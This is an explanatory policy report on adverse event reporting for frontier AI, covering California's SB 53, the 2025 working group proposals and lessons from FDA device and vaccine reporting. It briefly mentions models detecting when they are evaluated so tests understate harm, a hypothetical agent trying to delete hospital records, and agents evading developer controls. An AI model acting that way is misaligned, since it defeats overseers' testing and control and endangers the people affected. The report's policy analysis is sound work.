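# Adverse event reporting for frontier AI in California

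## Background: why California asked how to track AI harms after release

Adverse event reporting is a standing system through which manufacturers, professionals or members of the public tell a government body about harms and failures involving products already in use. Governments run such systems for vaccines, medical devices, aircraft and computer networks. In June 2025, a working group of academics convened by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed one for artificial intelligence (AI). In September 2025, the state enacted a much narrower reporting requirement in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Since 1 January 2026, the act has required the companies that build the most powerful AI models to report a few types of serious incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates California's response to disasters.

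### Frontier models, and what testing misses

A foundation model is an AI model that is expensive to train, learns from a large and varied body of data, and can serve many purposes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the working group's final report, calls the most capable of these "frontier models". Its examples, from March 2025, include OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0, which newer models have since overtaken. One frontier model can power a customer-service chatbot, a programming tool and a tutoring app, and the firm that sells each product is often not the firm that trained the model. Harm may therefore first appear where the model's developer cannot see it.

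Developers test their models before release, for instance by giving them exam questions or by asking specialists to try to get dangerous instructions from them. In 2025 Bommasani and colleagues described the available methods as nascent and ad hoc. A score on a multiple-choice exam written for people can be a poor guide to how a model behaves at work. Evaluators had limited techniques for finding out what a model can do, so a model that failed a test of a dangerous skill might still have had the skill. Models also tended to do worse in unfamiliar settings, and release exposes them to more settings than any laboratory can reproduce. There was also new evidence that models can often detect when they are being evaluated, in which case a test could understate the harm the model would do in use. The working group considered this effect benign at the time, but a possible sign of future trouble.

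Better tests could in principle fix much of this, but they would not help with harms that do not come from the model alone. The working group compares such harms to those from a knife, which is more dangerous on a playground than by itself. If thousands of businesses rely on the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the damage comes from their reliance, which nobody can measure until well after release.

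Legislators also had to decide when to act. The working group drew this problem from an international report on AI safety by 96 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Early rules based on thin evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may mean acting too late. The experts found the evidence already clear for scams, sexual imagery made without consent, biased or unreliable output, and privacy violations. They found growing but incomplete evidence for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control (a model acting harmfully without a human directly in charge). For these risks, forecasts of when large-scale harm might occur ranged from a few months to decades away.

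A reporting system can cover either kind of harm, but it will look different for each. Scams and false output would produce many reports, most of them minor, while loss of control would produce few, any one of which might matter a great deal. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is about the rare and severe kind. Its opening findings name hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as the dangers that prompted concern.

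### The vocabulary of reporting

Bommasani and colleagues define adverse event reporting as a proactive system for collecting information about relevant events from mandatory or voluntary reporters. For example, a doctor whose patient falls ill after a vaccination can file a report with the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, which two federal health agencies run. Regulators in transport and cybersecurity tend to call this incident reporting, as does SB 53.

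A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. For example, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself using other software) might try to delete a hospital's patient records and fail only because a permission setting blocks it. Nobody is hurt, but the hospital learns nearly as much about the agent as it would have if the records had been deleted. One of the main choices in designing a reporting system is whether to collect reports of near misses.

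Passive surveillance is monitoring that waits for reports to arrive instead of searching for cases. A drug regulator does this when it publishes a form and counts the reports it receives, whereas a more active regulator would search hospital records. Adverse event reporting is passive in this sense, although the working group calls it proactive. Officials set the system up in advance and then wait for reports, which is part of why it costs little. The AI Incidents Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, already takes a different approach. Its software searches news coverage for accounts of AI incidents, so nobody has to file a report, but it mostly finds incidents that journalists have already found.

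Underreporting occurs when people do not report events that they should. If a hundred clinics see the same fault and only ten report it, the agency has no way of knowing about the other ninety. A low count can therefore mean either that little went wrong or that few people filed reports. A legal duty to report does not solve this problem by itself. The working group cites evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of vaccine reactions.

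### From veto to law

California's first attempt at a law on frontier AI was SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024. According to the California Governor's Office's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), the bill would have required developers of large models, and the companies that supply the computing power to train them, to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. It would also have created a state body, the Board of Frontier Models, to oversee development. The San Francisco Public Press reported that 165 companies and organisations registered opposition to the bill.

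Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it took no account of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it would have applied stringent standards to even the most basic functions of a large system (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024). He announced the same day that three academics would help the state develop guardrails based on an empirical study of frontier models and their risks. They were Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's institute for human-centered AI; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former justice of the state's supreme court; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley.

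That day's announcement also covered SB 896, a bill that required Cal OES to expand its study of the threats generative AI might pose to critical infrastructure. The agency was already working with frontier model companies on risks to the energy supply. So when SB 53 made Cal OES the recipient of incident reports a year later, the agency had some familiarity with the industry, though its work had been on infrastructure and emergencies.

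In December 2024 the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2024) set out a plan to publish a draft, take public comments, and issue a final report by the following summer. The draft appeared on 18 March 2025. Staff of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, were among those who responded, sending *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report* (Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, 2025) on 8 April. The final report followed on 17 June 2025. It has no official force. The report describes itself as its writers' own scholarly work, which does not represent the positions of their institutions, and it argues neither for nor against any particular bill. The legislature nevertheless cited it in SB 53 as "the Governor's California Report".

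The state Senate passed a version of SB 53 on 28 May, before the final report came out. In June, Inside Global Tech, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington, described it as a whistleblower bill. By July the draft also required companies to report incidents. The San Francisco Public Press found that the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, had written it in response to the working group's guidance, and that it was at its strongest in July. Amendments in late August and on 5 September weakened it, following talks among the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. The amendments removed a requirement for outside audits, which had been one of the working group's main recommendations, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Reporters asked Wiener's office why the bill was amended and who had made individual edits, but a spokesperson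 said the office could not answer, so there is little public explanation of why the reporting duty shrank.

The Assembly passed SB 53 by 57 votes to 7 on 12 September 2025, and the Senate passed it by 29 to 8 the next day. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September. In its announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), his office called the law "responsive to the recommendations" of the working group. The group's three leaders wrote somewhat more cautiously in the same announcement that it "moves us towards" the principles in their report. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, the date given in the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

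### What SB 53 requires, and of whom

Incident reporting is one part of a longer law that mostly concerns what it calls catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident and in certain listed ways, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in damage. The law requires the biggest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, how it protects the model's weights (the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves), and how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. Each new or substantially changed frontier model must come with a transparency report on its intended uses and the restrictions on them, and the biggest developers must include summaries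 of their risk assessments. Those developers must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The law also forbids developers from retaliating against employees with safety duties who warn the authorities or their superiors of a serious danger or a breach of the law.

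Frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries describe what a developer intends and expects. An incident report describes something that has already happened, so it gives the state one of its few chances to compare those expectations with events. The legislature said incident reports would let officials monitor the effects of AI after release, which was also the working group's reason for wanting them, and would promptly warn public authorities of ongoing dangers. A system built mainly for learning needs many reports, including reports of minor incidents, but a few are enough for a warning system if they arrive quickly.

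The duties fall on two classes of company. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or has started training one and intends to pass that threshold. The count includes the first training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (further rounds of training that adjust a model's behaviour). A model that took 8 × 10^25 operations in its first run and another 3 × 10^25 in later training is therefore over the threshold, at 1.1 × 10^26.

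A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates include parent companies, so a small laboratory counts as large if its parent's revenue exceeds that threshold. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, publish the basic transparency report and respect the whistleblower protections. Only large frontier developers must also publish a framework, send summaries to Cal OES and run an internal channel for anonymous employee warnings, and only they face the law's civil penalties.

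The statute names no companies, but the San Francisco Public Press counted five in the Bay Area that met both thresholds in 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. The legislature wanted to spare smaller firms behind the frontier, though it acknowledged in its findings that these firms may one day pose catastrophic risks and that further legislation might then be needed. It also told the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and of the two classes of developer.

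### The questions any reporting system must answer

Bommasani and colleagues reduce the design of a reporting system to four choices: which events to report, what information to include, who must or may report, and who receives the reports. To illustrate these choices, suppose a clinic uses an assistant that a small software company built on a frontier model, and the assistant tells several patients to take twice the right dose of a medicine.

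- **Which events?** If a pharmacist catches every error before anyone swallows a pill, the designers of the system must have decided whether a near miss counts.
- **What information?** An investigator would want the version of the model, the instructions that the software company had added to it and the harm to each patient, but a form that asks for all of this will put some people off.
- **Which reporters?** The clinic knows the patients, the software company may hold the records of the conversations, and the model's developer may have neither.
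- **Which recipients?** A health regulator could act on the clinic, while other software companies that use the same model would want a warning, and neither will learn anything from a report that stays with an emergency agency.

The answer to one question can make the answer to another ineffective. For example, if only the model's developer has to report, the law will miss this case no matter how broadly it defines an event, unless someone at the clinic or the software company tells the developer about it.

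## What the working group proposed

Chapter 4 of the California Report partly answers these four questions. In about five pages, Bommasani and colleagues describe what a reporting system has to specify, four benefits it could bring, three difficulties in running one, and four principles for its design. They do not list reportable events, provide a draft form, or name the agency that should receive the reports.

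### Where the idea came from

The chapter builds on the work of the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advised the President on AI. In October 2023, NAIAC's *Creating Institutional Structures to Support Safer AI Systems* (2023) used cybersecurity as a model and called for a rapid response team, sponsored by several federal agencies, to catalogue AI incidents and record vulnerabilities. A month later, the committee issued "Improve Monitoring of Emerging Risks from AI through Adverse Event Reporting", a recommendation listed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology's archive, *NAIAC* (2025). In December, NAIAC's *Implementation of the NIST AI Safety Institute* (2023) suggested exploring a "safe harbor" or "test bed" where organisations could share information, including about adverse events.

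The California Report cites the November recommendation as the basis for its four benefits, and a footnote discloses that some of the report's authors also wrote that recommendation. Daniel E. Ho, a Stanford law professor, was a senior adviser to the working group and is listed as a member in NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024). The list also includes executives from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, and a co-founder of Anthropic. Because of the shared authorship, the agreement between the two documents is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be, although the idea came from a committee that included people from AI companies.

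Ho and two other contributors to the California Report, Lindsey Gailmard and Drew Spence, have since developed the argument further. On 30 June 2025, thirteen days after the final report, they published a short Stanford HAI brief, *Adverse Event Reporting for AI*. They then wrote a longer paper with Christie Lawrence, *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), which draws on 21 studies of American reporting systems and compares the design of 11 systems.

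### What a system must specify

Bommasani and colleagues define a reportable event by its outcome, which may be "realized harm" or some other unintended or detrimental result. It is unclear whether this includes near misses. For example, an agent that tries to delete a hospital's records and fails has produced an unintended result but no harm. The chapter mentions near misses as something monitoring reveals in other fields, but does not address whether a reporting system for AI should collect them.

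When deciding what information to collect, the system's designers must choose whether reporters may remain anonymous or have their names kept confidential, as pilots can when they report safety problems to NASA. The working group notes that governments usually require businesses to report but make reporting voluntary for the public, and that officials have to weigh the reliability of reports against the staff time needed to process them. The designers must also decide who sees individual reports and who sees only totals. Recipients could include regulators, other developers, companies further along the supply chain and the public.

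Gailmard and colleagues later added two items to the list: the deadline for reporting, and the penalties and legal protections that give people a reason to comply. If a law specified the right events and reporters but neglected these two items, reports could still arrive too late to be useful, or not at all.

### The claimed benefits

The working group's main argument is that reporting can reveal harms nobody predicted. Most safety rules require a regulator to identify a danger in advance, but a reporting rule can cover a type of harm, such as injury, property loss or financial loss, whatever its cause. For example, if people followed a chatbot's advice on fasting and some were hospitalized, a rule covering any hospital admission linked to a chatbot would apply even if no official had thought about fasting.

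Such reports would also give a company less discretion over what to disclose, because an actual event triggers them. Gailmard and colleagues contrast them with periodic disclosures to investors, in which a company assesses its own risks.

Reports alone cannot show how common a harm is. Forty reports of dangerous dosage advice would be alarming if an assistant had answered 10,000 questions about doses, a rate of one in 250. If it had answered 40 million, the rate would be one in a million. Gailmard and colleagues therefore say that regulators also need usage statistics, which developers hold. The working group also notes that reporting complements randomised trials and large studies but does not replace them.

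The second benefit is preventing costly accidents. Two companies using the same model might each see one odd failure and dismiss it, while an agency receiving both reports could notice a shared fault and warn everyone else. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence from other fields that reporting can prevent costly incidents and recalls. The warning still has to lead to a repair, and *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) notes that incident reporting in healthcare works best when it is tied to standard corrective actions.

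The third benefit is better coordination between government and industry. If every developer describes events in the same format, officials can compare reports across companies, and companies know what officials expect.

Finally, the working group says that reporting costs little compared with other ways of regulating AI. A company incurs reporting costs only when something goes wrong, and the state can ask for less paperwork for minor events. Because the system is passive, the agency does not have to inspect companies continuously, and it can use existing offices and computer systems.

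### The difficulties, and the question of cost

Defining a reportable event is the first of the working group's three challenges. The definition has to be broad enough to include unforeseen risks but narrow enough that officials can make sense of the reports they receive. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found that, as of July 2025, experts had not agreed on what an AI "incident" was.

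The second challenge, institutional capacity, is hard to reconcile with the claim of low cost. The working group says that an agency must commit staff and money continuously and that investigation may be expensive. It cites an estimate that the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) will spend billions of dollars over ten years to administer and review mandatory reports of cyber incidents. Even $1 billion over that period would average $100 million a year. Gailmard and colleagues put the 2024 budget of the U.S. AI Safety Institute, then the federal government's main technical body for AI safety, at $10 million.

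The two claims can both be true. The working group calls reporting cheap compared with other proposals, and licensing every model or auditing every company might well cost more. CISA's system also covers sixteen sectors, including energy, transport and finance, whereas few companies train frontier models. A duty limited to those companies would produce far fewer reports. Stanford HAI adds that a government can start small, expand later and use partnerships, so it does not necessarily need a new agency or massive new spending.

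But most of the savings come from collecting reports passively, and an agency that doesn't read and investigate them will not discover unexpected harms or warn anyone about a shared fault. Costs would also rise if millions of users could file reports, as the working group wants, because officials would have to sort the useful ones from the rest. The group replies that clear criteria make investigations easier, and that the benefits of CISA's system probably far exceed its costs. It bases the second claim on estimates of the cost of cyber incidents, which it admits vary widely, and it offers no comparable estimate for AI. It seems that a basic system would be cheap to set up, but one that delivered all four benefits would need a substantial permanent staff.

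Underreporting is the third challenge. The working group suggests that reporting works best for risks that companies and the government both want to reduce. A developer may welcome official help after a theft of its model weights. It has less reason to report that its chatbot gave advice that injured a customer, since the customer might sue. The group recommends safe harbours (legal protections for those who report) and other incentives. It also points out that companies can report only the events they are equipped to notice.

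People disagree about whether reporting would lead to more lawsuits. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer warned that it could, and that this would make a federal system hard to enact. A representative of the Future Society, a non-profit, replied that a well-designed system would reduce the risk, because a company that had learned from reported incidents could show a court that it had acted reasonably. Her argument does not apply to a company that reports a fault but leaves it in place.

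### Starting with a short list

The first of the four principles is to share reports with agencies that have expertise and legal authority in the relevant field. The working group would let reports stay confidential to protect trade secrets, but suggests that agencies could pass anonymised findings to other developers who might benefit from them.

The working group also advised beginning with "a tightly defined set of harms". Reporting systems in other fields have sometimes required too much and received more reports than officials could usefully analyse. With a short list, reporters know what to send, and the agency can learn to handle reports before it asks for more. Gailmard and colleagues cite the Sentinel Initiative, a safety monitoring programme at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which began with narrow criteria and expanded later.

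This advice seems to undercut the argument that reporting can find harms nobody has listed, but how far depends on how lawmakers shorten the list. They could limit it by severity, for instance to deaths and injuries that need hospital treatment, which would exclude most events but still cover those with unexpected causes, including the fasting advice. Or they could limit it to particular dangers, such as hacking or help with biological weapons, which would exclude the fasting cases however many people fell ill. Thierer prefers something closer to the second approach, with a focus on critical incidents "involving very specific capabilities". The working group's wording permits either approach, but only a list based on severity keeps much of the benefit that the group puts first, and even that list would miss small harms to many people, such as one that costs a million people a few dollars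 each.

The working group proposed that agencies frequently review submissions, look for new kinds of risk and revise the reporting criteria accordingly. To widen the list, agencies also need evidence from outside the mandatory reports, which cover only what is already on it. If developers have to report only hacking, for example, officials could read every report without learning that anyone had been fasting.

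Voluntary reports can provide it. Gailmard and colleagues recommend two tiers, with mandatory reports for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary reports for less severe harms. In the fasting example, the process would work like this:

1. Patients and doctors send in voluntary reports, which the short list does not restrict.
2. Officials notice that several reports describe the same kind of advice.
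3. The agency adds injuries from health advice to the list of events that developers must report.
4. Developers search their own records and send in cases that patients and doctors had missed.

The third step requires legal authority, and the working group suggests that lawmakers consider giving agencies enough of it to expand the criteria. It cites as precedent California's data breach law, which the legislature has amended several times to cover new types of information. Those amendments show that a legislature can expand a list, but not that an agency can. Gailmard and colleagues describe several legal tools for keeping a system up to date. A mandate for periodic review requires someone to assess whether the list is still adequate, but may produce only a recommendation. A sunset clause, which makes a requirement expire on a set date, forces lawmakers to reconsider it. Rulemaking authority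 lets the agency itself change the list, and is the only one of these tools that does not depend on the legislature acting again.

If an agency can add to the list of reportable events, companies might accept a short list and then find that officials had made it much longer. A statute could reduce this worry by setting a minimum severity and letting the agency add only kinds of event above it.

Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that a narrow start could direct scarce resources towards more speculative dangers, though they say this does not make existing problems such as bias less important. The working group also tells agencies to search constantly for gaps in what they know. That would help with harms that nobody reports, but the active work would add to the cost of a system that is cheap because it is passive.

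### Combining mandatory and voluntary reports

The third principle is to require developers to report and invite users to do so. Developers know most about how a model works, while users and the companies that build products on it are more likely to see what happens to people. Dixon and Frase (2024) had already made this case in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, which looked at reporting systems in other fields and favoured a hybrid for AI. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published the paper, describes three channels: mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting.

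There is some evidence that adding reporting channels helps identify more incidents. Wei and Heim cite a study of an emergency room where healthcare staff identified most new incidents, but patients, their families and the hospital's risk managers helped identify some. Having several channels may matter even more for AI than for a hospital, because knowledge of an event such as the clinic's wrong doses is split among separate organisations.

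### The exemption for tested models

Under the same principle, the working group suggests that the state could exempt developers from mandatory reporting if they did enough "verifiable pre-market testing" and published a summary of the results. The proposal refers in one place to satisfying "certain reporting requirements" and in another to exemption from "the mandatory requirements", so it is unclear how much reporting a developer could avoid. The group does not say how much testing would be enough or who would verify it.

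The idea has some merit because an exemption would give developers a reason to test thoroughly and publish what they found, while a duty to report harm does little to reward them for preventing it. Developers have been reluctant to publish such information. In the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, 14 major developers scored an average of 47% for transparency about risks and 31% for transparency about how they mitigate those risks. A published summary could also help customers before anyone was harmed, while an incident report would come too late for the first victim.

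If the exemption replaces reporting, though, it conflicts with the reason for having a reporting system, which is that tests miss some harms. Stanford HAI's brief, by three contributors to the California Report, says that testing "is important, but it is not enough". An exempt developer might also have the most widely used model, and the state would then lose its best source of information. Officials would have no good way to check whether the tests that earned the exemption had predicted the model's actual harms.

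A smaller reward would avoid most of these problems. The state could require less paperwork for minor events of the kinds the tests had covered, and keep the full duty for serious harm and anything the tests had not anticipated. This would fit the group's suggestion that documentation should scale with the severity of the event. Developers would still benefit from testing, and the state would still learn about failures that testing missed.

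### Using powers that already exist

The last principle is that governments can often act on reports without passing new laws about AI. Governor Newsom had already ordered California's agencies in 2023 to review their powers under existing law. At the federal level, Gailmard and colleagues point to the FDA, the Federal Trade Commission and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which have recall or enforcement powers over unsafe or deceptive products, whether or not those products contain AI. Gailmard and colleagues also propose sending reports through existing systems where possible, so that a report of an AI failure in a medical device would go to the FDA's database instead of a separate AI database.

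This works only if the report reaches an agency with the relevant power. No agency may have authority over some events, such as an AI agent evading its developer's controls without harming a patient, driver or customer. The working group considers reports of these events useful too, because they would show lawmakers where new authority is needed.

### A broader framework: Wei and Heim

Wei and Heim addressed the same problem from outside the working group in a November 2025 paper. They reviewed writing on AI governance and on incident reporting in nine industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. From this review they developed a framework of seven dimensions along which reporting systems differ, and used it to classify American systems from those industries. The table shows the seven dimensions alongside the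 working group's and Stanford's lists.

| Design choice | Bommasani and colleagues | Gailmard and colleagues | Wei and Heim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Not a separate item | Not a separate item | Policy goal |
| Events | Reportable events | Reportable events | Type of incident; level of risk materialisation |
| Content of reports | Reported information | Reportable information and process | Anonymity of reporters only |
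| Reporters | Reporting entities | Reporting entities | Actors submitting reports |
| Deadline | Not a separate item | Reporting timeline | Not a separate item |
| Inducement to report | Discussed under underreporting | Penalties and protections | Enforcement of reporting |
| Recipients and follow-up | Information sharing | Information sharing | Actors receiving reports; post-reporting actions |

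Wei and Heim deliberately leave out operational details, so their framework is less helpful than the working group's for deciding which questions a reporting form should include. But it defines events more precisely, dividing them into four stages: hazard, situation, near miss and harm event. An agent's tendency to ignore instructions is a hazard. Giving that agent access to a hospital's records creates a situation. If the agent tries to delete the records but a permission setting blocks it, that is a near miss, and if the deletion succeeds, it is a harm event. A legislature that specified which of these stages must be reported would remove the uncertainty about near misses in the working group's definition.

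They also distinguish four responses to a report: sharing the information, disclosing it publicly, auditing the company and taking regulatory action. The working group discusses information sharing at length, but an agency that can share a report may have no power to audit the company.

The most important addition is the policy goal. Wei and Heim distinguish safety learning, which helps people prevent accidents, from accountability, which holds someone responsible for them. They say systems that pursue both are rare because the goals tend to require opposite designs. People report their own mistakes more readily if the recipient cannot punish them, but accountability requires a recipient with the power to punish.

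The working group mostly describes a system for learning, but it also wants reports to go to agencies with enforcement powers and those agencies to use them. A company that expects its report to start an investigation has a reason to describe the event as vaguely as the law allows, or to decide that it was not reportable. The group's safe harbours would reduce this problem, but every protection for reporters limits what enforcement agencies can do. Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need separate systems, such as a voluntary one for companies to share information and learn from each other, and another for citizens to report harms and prompt an audit.

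## Lessons from medical device and vaccine reporting

The FDA runs a reporting system for medical devices that serves both safety learning and accountability, a combination that may be rare. The agency uses the same reports to warn doctors about a faulty product and to decide whether to pursue a recall. It also runs the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Both systems are decades old, so researchers have had time to count the reports that were late, contained little information or were never submitted.

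### From a faulty pump to a recall

Hospitals must report serious injuries that they suspect a medical device caused, without waiting for proof of a fault. Suppose an infusion pump, which feeds medicine into a vein, gives a patient ten times the intended dose of a painkiller, and the patient needs intensive care. If a nurse suspects the pump, the hospital must report the injury, even though she may have typed in the wrong number. The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* divides reporting duties among manufacturers, importers and "user facilities", such as hospitals and nursing homes.

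| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | Event that needs action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or that the FDA has designated | FDA | 5 working days |
| Importer | Death or serious injury | FDA and manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
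| Importer | Malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | Manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| User facility | Death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| User facility | Serious injury | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |

The hospital has ten working days to tell the manufacturer about the pump, and the manufacturer then has 30 calendar days to tell the FDA. The agency may therefore not learn of the injury for about six weeks, even if both meet their deadlines. If the pump had failed during a test with no patient attached, the manufacturer would still have to report the malfunction once it found out, provided a repeat would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone. The hospital could report the malfunction voluntarily but would not have to. Doctors' offices do not count as user facilities, so they have no duty to report.

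Medical device manufacturers must keep a file of complaints and evaluate whether each one describes a reportable event, so they can't avoid the duty to report by leaving complaints unread. Complaints include phone calls and emails that allege a problem with a device's quality, safety or performance.

The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). According to *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, the records contain the names of the device and its manufacturer, the type of event, the dates of the event and the report, and a short written account, with any follow-up by the manufacturer. The follow-up can be quite specific, because a hospital can send a broken device back to the manufacturer. *High shocking and pacing impedances due to defibrillation lead calcification*, a study of the wires that connect a defibrillator to the heart,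 used MAUDE to find when each wire was made, when the manufacturer got it back, and what the manufacturer found when it examined the wire.

The FDA uses the database to decide whether to warn doctors or the public and whether to take regulatory action such as a recall, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025). The agency also runs a more active programme, MedSun, which receives reports from more than 300 clinical facilities that work with the FDA to detect and understand problems.

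In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single public database meant to replace MAUDE and six others. The seven old databases handled about 6 million reports a year and cost about $37 million a year to operate, or roughly $6 a report. This supports the working group's view that collecting reports is cheap, although the figure is for operating the databases and probably excludes most of the work of investigating the reports. The FDA planned to move device reports to AEMS by the end of May, but *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026) still drew on MAUDE in August. The new database does not change who has to report or when, as the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026).

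### The rotavirus vaccine

VAERS accepts reports from almost anyone. In July 1999, CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* explained that manufacturers had to pass on every adverse event reported to them. The agencies encouraged doctors and nurses to report anything that a vaccine might have caused, and patients and their families could report too. Because the system sets so few conditions on reports, its value depends on how officials check them. Their best-known success concerned RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus. At the time, the virus put about 50,000 young American children in hospital each year.

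The rotavirus vaccine RotaShield reached the American market on 31 August 1998. In trials, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel folds into the next and blocks it, compared with 1 of 4,633 in the control group. The difference was not statistically significant, but the manufacturer listed the condition on the label as a possible reaction, and the CDC's vaccine advisers recommended watching for it.

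Between 18 December 1998 and 2 June 1999, VAERS received ten reports of intussusception after RotaShield. It had received four for all other vaccines in the preceding eight years, according to CDC's later account, *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*. Most of the infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose, usually the first, whereas chance cases would have been spread more evenly. Officials telephoned doctors and parents for details. By 7 July they had 15 reports, and X-rays had confirmed the diagnosis in every one. Eight of the infants had needed surgery, and one had lost seven inches of bowel, but all recovered.

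The number of reports did not look alarming by itself. The manufacturer estimated that doctors had given 1.5 million doses, and New York hospital records showed a normal intussusception rate of 51 cases per 100,000 infants per year. One week of observation after each dose adds up to about 29,000 years of infant life, in which about 15 infants would develop the condition without the vaccine. The CDC expected 14 to 16 cases and had reports of 11. But its officials knew that doctors report only some of the cases they see, so the real number might have been much higher.

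To find out, the CDC used data that did not depend on anyone filing a report. Researchers at Kaiser Permanente, a health-care provider in Northern California, searched hospital records and found a rate of 314 cases per 100,000 infant-years in the week after a dose, compared with 45 among infants who had never had the vaccine. After they adjusted for age, the risk was 5.7 times as high, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 50 because only one vaccinated infant at Kaiser had fallen ill within a week. Health officials in Minnesota found a similar rate of 292.

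On 16 July 1999 the CDC recommended postponing use of the vaccine. It acknowledged that none of its evidence was conclusive, but all three sources gave cause for concern. Waiting would also do fairly little harm, since the next rotavirus season was four to six months away in most of the country and better data would arrive before then.

Two larger studies confirmed the link between the vaccine and intussusception. One compared 429 infants with intussusception and 1,763 without it across 19 states. It found that infants were 37 times as likely to develop the condition three to seven days after their first dose as unvaccinated infants (95% confidence interval 12.6 to 110.1). The other followed 463,277 children in managed care organisations and found that they were 30 times as likely (8.8 to 104.9). The vaccine caused roughly one extra case per 5,000 to 11,000 vaccinated infants. The manufacturer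 withdrew it in October 1999, less than a year after the first report.

By the end of that year, VAERS had received 112 reports, and reviewers and doctors confirmed 98 of them. The 15 reports behind the July recommendation were fewer than one in seven of that total. VAERS missed most cases but still worked here because officials treated a small cluster of reports as a reason to look for evidence elsewhere.

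The case is weaker support for the working group's main argument, that reporting can reveal harms nobody predicted, because intussusception was already on the label and doctors had instructions to look for it. It was also easy to spot. The CDC attributes the success to a distinctive illness that appeared soon after vaccination, at a rate of about one case per 10,000 doses. Paralysis from the oral polio vaccine was far rarer, at one case in 750,000 to 1.2 million doses, and the agency considers slow-developing illnesses even harder to link to a vaccine.

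### Signals without a count of users

The CDC could work out an expected number of cases because it knew roughly how many doses infants had received. Analysts of drug reports often have no such figure. Instead they can compare reports with other reports, a method known as disproportionality analysis. One common version is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). Here is an invented example for a medicine, A, and liver failure:

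| | Liver failure | Any other event | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine A | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other medicines | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Liver failure makes up 30 of A's 1,000 reports, or 3%, and 1,000 of the other 100,000, or 1%. The PRR is the first share divided by the second:

PRR = (30 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (1,000 ÷ 100,000) = 3

This is a signal, meaning a reason to investigate. It does not mean that A is three times as dangerous as other medicines. Suppose 3 million people take A, so there is one report of liver failure for every 100,000 users. Medicine B, whose reports are part of the table's second row, has 500,000 users and 5,000 reports, including 50 of liver failure. Liver failure makes up 1% of B's reports, which gives a PRR of about 1 and no signal. But B has one report of liver failure for every 10,000 users, ten times A's rate.

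The ratio can also change without any change in risk. If a television programme about A prompted 2,000 people to report headaches, liver failure would make up only 30 of A's 3,000 reports, and the signal would disappear. If instead a doctor and the manufacturer had each reported all 30 cases of liver failure, the ratio would almost double, to 5.8. The Scientist's *The FDA's New Adverse Event Dashboard* warns that AEMS contains duplicates of this kind and that reports surge after press coverage. AEMS also does not calculate disproportionality, so users have to calculate it themselves or rely on raw counts.

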